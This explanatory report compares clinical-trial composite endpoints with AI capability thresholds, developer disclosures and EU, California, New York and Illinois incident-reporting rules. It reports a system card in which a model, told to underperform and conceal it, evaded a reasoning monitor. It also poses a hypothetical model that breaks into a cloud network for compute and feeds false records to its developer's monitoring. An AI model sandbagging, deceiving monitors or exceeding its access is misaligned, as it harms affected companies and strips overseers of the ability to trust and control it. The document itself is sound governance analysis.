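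**Contested rankings.** Most trialists rank death first. *Win Ratio in Biomedical Science* (2025) covers 82 studies, of which 55 ranked death from any cause first and 20 ranked cardiovascular death first. Three put mortality third, but only because they ranked early deaths and severe complications above long-term survival. Trialists agree less about the events below death. The *REACT SHOCK trial protocol and analysis plan* (2025), for a trial of blood pressure targets in critically ill patients, ranks strokes above cardiac arrest in the main analysis and below it in a planned alternative. Running both analyses is a good way to check whether the ranking affects the result.

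Who ranks the components, and when, also matters. For a trial of replacement heart valves, *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint* (2026) used a ranking by ten physicians, though patients might have chosen a different order. The physicians settled the ranking after the 30-day results were public but before anyone analysed the one-year outcomes.

### Weights and whole-patient rankings

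A weighted composite weights each event by its severity. If a death counts as 1 and an admission as 0.2, the invented trial with 1,000 patients per arm scores 80 in the control arm (60 deaths plus 100 admitted patients at 0.2 each) and 72 in the drug arm. The drug's benefit is 10%, compared with 20% on the ordinary composite. If an admission counts as 0.5, the benefit is 18%. The weights make the trialists' values explicit, but people can reasonably disagree about what the weights should be.

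Researchers developed desirability of outcome ranking for antibiotic trials. It sorts patients by overall outcome into ordered categories, such as alive without events, alive after an admission, and dead. Trialists then calculate the chance that a random treated patient did better than a random control patient, counting ties as half. In the nine-pair example, each arm has one patient in each category, so the chance is 50% and the drug shows no benefit. The win ratio of 1.67 came entirely from the drug patients' events happening later.

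### What two AI developers disclose

AI developers have no equivalent of CONSORT, so how much readers learn about each condition of a threshold depends on the company. The table compares OpenAI's system card for Astra, on the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, with the sabotage section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which addresses the conditions in the company's threshold for misaligned AI.

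| Condition | Result | Uncertainty | Elicitation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** zero-day exploits in many hardened systems | Broke into a browser and an operating system | No total number of targets | Web access, up to 64 subagents, no ideas from experts | Tests, then judgement about "many" |
| **OpenAI:** novel attacks from start to finish | Solved 9 of 10 simulated attacks at least once, with an average success rate of 59% | No interval | No number of attempts | Outside tests, then judgement |
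| **Anthropic:** heavy reliance and extensive access | Heavy use in research, training and security, sometimes with no human operator | Less knowledge of use outside the company | Not applicable | The company's own knowledge |
| **Anthropic:** moderate autonomy and subterfuge | Capable but not fully reliable at tasks that take a specialist hours | Discusses whether sandbagging could distort the picture | Refers readers to the system card | Tests and argument |

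OpenAI discloses much more about individual tests, but it gives a single finding for the whole threshold and doesn't specify whether Astra met one condition or both. This resembles a trial analysis that counts only each patient's first event. If meeting any one condition is enough to cross a threshold, the developer can declare it crossed and stop investigating the other conditions, even though they may require different safeguards.

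OpenAI also doesn't report how many targets it tested. It describes "several" expert-led evaluations on targets "including" a browser and an operating system, and reports success on those two. The total matters because two successes out of two would be much stronger evidence about "many" systems than two out of ten.

OpenAI also reports most of its capability scores without uncertainty intervals, an omission that matters most for small tests. In a new test of escaping restricted software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, or 45%. The 95% interval runs from about 27% to 65%.

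Some of OpenAI's practice is close to what trialists recommend. When it retired two biology tests, it published Astra's scores on them one last time and explained the tests' flaws. In one test, earlier versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI did not do the same for two saturated cybersecurity tests that it had also retired.

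The card reports that OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, and OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound.

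In its risk report, Anthropic instead assesses the danger from all its models after taking safeguards into account. The executive summary rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" and gives no separate finding for each condition, so a reader cannot tell from the rating how much of the reassurance comes from the model's limits and how much from monitoring. For each threat, Anthropic also considers both the risk its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, a comparison that would be useful in system cards.

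### A model reporting table

The table below applies the trialists' rule to an invented model. The model crosses the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in at least five of ten listed systems, or complete at least half of its attacks on a test network when given only a goal.

| Condition | Result | Uncertainty | Elicitation | Basis | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws in at least 5 of 10 systems | 7 of 10 | One flaw may have been in the training data | Three 48-hour runs per system, full tools, refusals removed | Test | Met |
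| Exploits them in at least 5 of 10 systems | 4 of 10 | Runs on two more systems reached the time limit | Same | Test, plus expert view that both attacks might have worked | Cannot rule out |
| Completes at least half of its attacks on a test network | 9 of 30 | 17% to 48% | 30 attempts, full tools, refusals removed | Test | Not met |
| **Whole threshold** | | | | **Rule fixed before testing** | **Cannot rule out** |

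The last row follows from the others. The two conditions about flaws are joined by AND, so the doubt about exploiting them makes it uncertain whether the model meets both. Meeting the network condition would have been enough by itself, but the model did not meet it, so the overall result is also uncertain.

Notes under the table should identify the model version, the test dates, the framework version and the people who made each judgement. They should also list any planned tests that the developer dropped. None of this requires publishing the flaws or instructions for exploiting them. If a result is too sensitive to publish, the developer could keep the row and state that it has withheld the figure.

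### One verdict or a profile

With this much detail, a developer might publish the profile and drop the overall verdict. A single cut-off treats models that score 49% and 51% very differently, although they are about equally dangerous. A profile also helps a developer match its safeguards to what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows curves of performance at different levels of reasoning effort instead of single scores. It also reports that the models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. Outsiders could check this claim when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach later that month.

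The win ratio and similar methods would be less useful here because they show which of two groups did better, while a developer needs to know whether one model is too dangerous. A model that scores lower than its predecessor on every outcome could still be above the threshold. In a weighted total, weak results in biology could offset a dangerous result in cybersecurity. Developers could still usefully borrow the practice of agreeing on the order of severity in advance and reporting the most serious capability first.

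Anthropic has already moved partly away from a single trigger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under its old policy, the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The news site Semafor described the February 2026 change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release a more powerful internal model, but it was not slowing development broadly. That may have been the right response, but outsiders had no rule fixed in advance to judge it against. A company could raise its rating from "very low" to "low" and then to "moderate" without reaching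 a point at which it had promised to stop.

A rating can also combine the likelihood of harm with uncertainty about that likelihood. In a September system card, Anthropic explained that the higher rating of "low" reflected increased uncertainty. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "low" whether the company thinks harm has become more likely or is less sure that it is unlikely. In February, Anthropic had reported the two separately for novel weapons, which it rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

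Mowshowitz wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", and to set a much higher bar for relaxing their rules when a decision is pending.

Graded levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, are a partial compromise. They make each step smaller, but each level needs its own cut-off and required response to be more than a label. A five-level scale would have four boundaries open to dispute.

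Clinical trials offer a better way to combine the two approaches. Researchers use the composite to decide whether the trial succeeded, and doctors use the components to interpret the result. A developer could likewise keep one trigger for each threshold, with a minimum response fixed in advance, and use the profile to decide what else to do. For the invented model, a finding of "cannot rule out" would trigger the minimum safeguards immediately. The developer would then use the profile to focus the next round of testing on the two systems where the model ran out of time.

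## How laws define thresholds and reportable incidents

A developer that ignored its own capability threshold used to risk little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that breach their own published frameworks. New York will gain the same power in 2027 and Illinois in 2028. In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. All four sets of rules leave capability thresholds largely to the developers. However, they do define the incidents that developers must report, and they define them as composites.

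### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes from a model's training compute. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant to only a small number of companies. The Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office. Under the Act, from August 2, 2026, the Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

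The chapter's equivalent of a capability threshold is a "systemic risk tier". According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must define their tiers by capability but can add other measures, such as a model's tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Companies must always set tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This requirement probably explains why OpenAI's governance framework has a tier for manipulation when its Preparedness Framework does not. A threshold that depends on the word "significantly" may not count as measurable unless the company also specifies how to measure it.

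**Acceptance criteria.** The company must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers might get around. This puts much of the burden of proof on the company. Companies choose how much risk to accept, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must set the criteria in advance and so cannot adjust them to suit a release decision.

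A company must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions. For example, a company whose best model is at tier 2 might forecast a 30% chance of reaching tier 3 by June and a 70% chance by December. The AI Office could then ask whether the safeguards for tier 3 will be ready by June. The public may see only a summary of the framework.

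**External evaluation.** Independent evaluators must test the model before release, with two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. It must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no materially different route to harm.
- The company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

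The first exception relies on the company's own scores, so weak elicitation could both hide a danger and exempt the model from the outside test that might reveal it. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

After a serious incident, the company must send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

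| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a cyberattack, so the deadlines do not follow the order of severity. This is probably because a cyberattack can spread while officials wait for the report. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

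### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework. The text enacted in September 2025, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but sets no such thresholds itself. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans.

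A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain kind. The disaster must combine a large enough harm with a listed cause:

$$\text{disaster} = (N > 50 \,\lor\, D > \$1\text{ billion}) \land (W \lor U \lor E)$$

*N* is the number of people killed or seriously injured, and *D* is the damage to property. *W* is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *U* is conduct without meaningful human oversight that either is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. *E* is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

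Harm to people and damage to property are counted separately, so an incident that kills 40 people and destroys property worth $900 million meets neither threshold. Fifty-one serious injuries count the same as 51 deaths. All the harm must also come from a single incident. A model that carried out 1,000 separate ransomware attacks costing $2 million each would cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the threshold.

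The law excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a risk just because a rival's model provides the same information, which guards against the "risk creep" described earlier. According to CalMatters (2025), critics complain that the definition leaves out disinformation, environmental harm and discrimination.

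A "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report, is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

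Only the fourth component can provide a warning before anyone is harmed. The other three differ greatly in how severe the harm must be. One broken wrist is enough for the first or third, while a cyberattack that causes $900 million in damage but no injuries does not meet the second. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines the same term more broadly, also counting weight theft that leads to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but not what developers must report.

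The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for reports from developers and the public. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the agency must produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

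### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, 2025). The governor signed the act in December after negotiating changes, which became law on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text drops the ban and adopts California's two definitions (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

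Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), uses the same two definitions. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework. The act does not expressly require an independent judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold.

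| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | July 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Covers | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; framework duty above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who sets capability thresholds | Developer, within the Code's rules | Developer | Developer | Developer |
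| Who receives incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

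### When a developer rewrites or breaches a threshold

Suppose a developer's framework requires stricter security for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 55%. Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a fine for breach of the framework if the developer releases the model without the extra security. The same release may be lawful if the developer first raises the threshold to 70%. The developer must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, but it can release the model before publishing them, and the law sets no standard for the justification. New York and Illinois have the same 30-day rule.

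The EU's Code gives a regulator more information. A company that changes its framework must record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. It must also explain to the AI Office in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, and the office can question that explanation regardless of where the company has now set the threshold. The company must review its framework at least once a year, and each review must list any times the company failed to follow the framework.

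A developer that misreads its own framework has little protection under SB 53. The law makes an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for breaches of the framework. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's belief that its framework's wording was ambiguous might excuse its statements about compliance, but not a failure to apply the safeguards if the critics' reading was right.

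These rules give developers a reason to write vague thresholds, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to respond "appropriately". A $1 million fine is also small for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. It is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million.

Other laws may therefore matter more. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so the state could still rely on a breach of SB 53. But the state is also seeking court orders against OpenAI, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaches its own framework.

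### One incident under four sets of rules

The following hypothetical incident takes place in March 2027, when all three state laws will be in force. The developer earns $5 billion a year, trained its model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and sells it in all three states and the EU, where it has signed the Code.

Employees ask the model to speed up some software. The model breaks into a cloud company's network and uses its machines to get more computing power. It also sends false records to the developer's monitoring system. The attack costs the cloud company $40 million but injures nobody. The cloud company alerts the developer on March 1, and staff find the false records that day. After a review, the developer concludes on March 8 that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

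Under California's definition, the developer would check each component:

1. **Weights:** not met, because nobody stole or altered them.
2. **Catastrophe:** not met. An unsupervised cyberattack is a listed cause, but $40 million is far below $1 billion.
3. **Loss of control:** not met, because nobody was injured.
4. **Deception:** met, because the model deceived the monitoring system during ordinary work and the developer found a materially increased catastrophic risk.

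The developer must therefore report the incident, but the deadline depends on what "discovering" means. It is March 16 if discovering the incident means finding the false records, and March 23 if it means finishing the review.

New York's definition gives the same result with a different deadline. The developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred "or" from learning enough to reasonably believe that one did. If the developer knew enough on March 1 but did not make the determination until March 8, the reasonable-belief period ends on March 4 and the determination period ends on March 11. The law does not specify that the earlier date applies. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, so its deadline would be March 4.

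In the EU, the developer doesn't need to consider deception or catastrophic risk. The attack was probably a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report is due by March 6. Under the Code, such an incident can also require the developer to reassess its framework and its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The state laws don't expressly require the developer to reconsider whether the model has crossed a threshold, although its own framework might.

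Small changes to the facts make the rules diverge further.

| Version of the incident | Three state laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Report | Report |
| The model hides nothing | No report | Report |
| The model hides nothing, and one technician breaks a wrist | Report | Report |
| The model hides nothing, and the damage is $900 million | No report | Report |
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is injured | No report | Report |

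New York's original version might have covered more of these cases. According to Mondaq, that version counted unauthorised access to weights, or a model doing something no user had requested, as a "safety incident" if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm.

### Should the law set capability thresholds?

A statutory threshold would apply to every covered developer. Today, two companies can test equally capable models, reach opposite findings under their own definitions and both comply with the law. No company could loosen a statutory threshold when it had a finished model ready to release. A company would also lose less business by respecting the threshold, because its covered competitors would have to respect it too. That would partly address Anthropic's reason for not committing to the strongest safeguards unilaterally, though the law would not bind competitors outside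 its reach.

The main argument for letting developers set thresholds is that they can act faster than legislatures. Anthropic wrote three versions of its AI research threshold in 134 days, while the RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Legislators also use vague language. For example, SB 53 does not define "expert-level assistance", so a statutory threshold with similar wording could leave a court to settle the kind of dispute companies and their critics now have.

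Even compute thresholds are hard to keep current. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement on the final text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission explore capability-related criteria. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, state legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the state's law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, but the legislature does not have to act on them.

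The law would do better to name the dangers that need thresholds and let a regulator set a minimum definition of each, which the regulator could update without new legislation. Developers could adopt stricter definitions but not looser ones. The Code already names four dangers and requires measurable tiers, but it sets no common minimum definitions. A regulator would need enough experts to write them. The chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that nobody in the office had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development.
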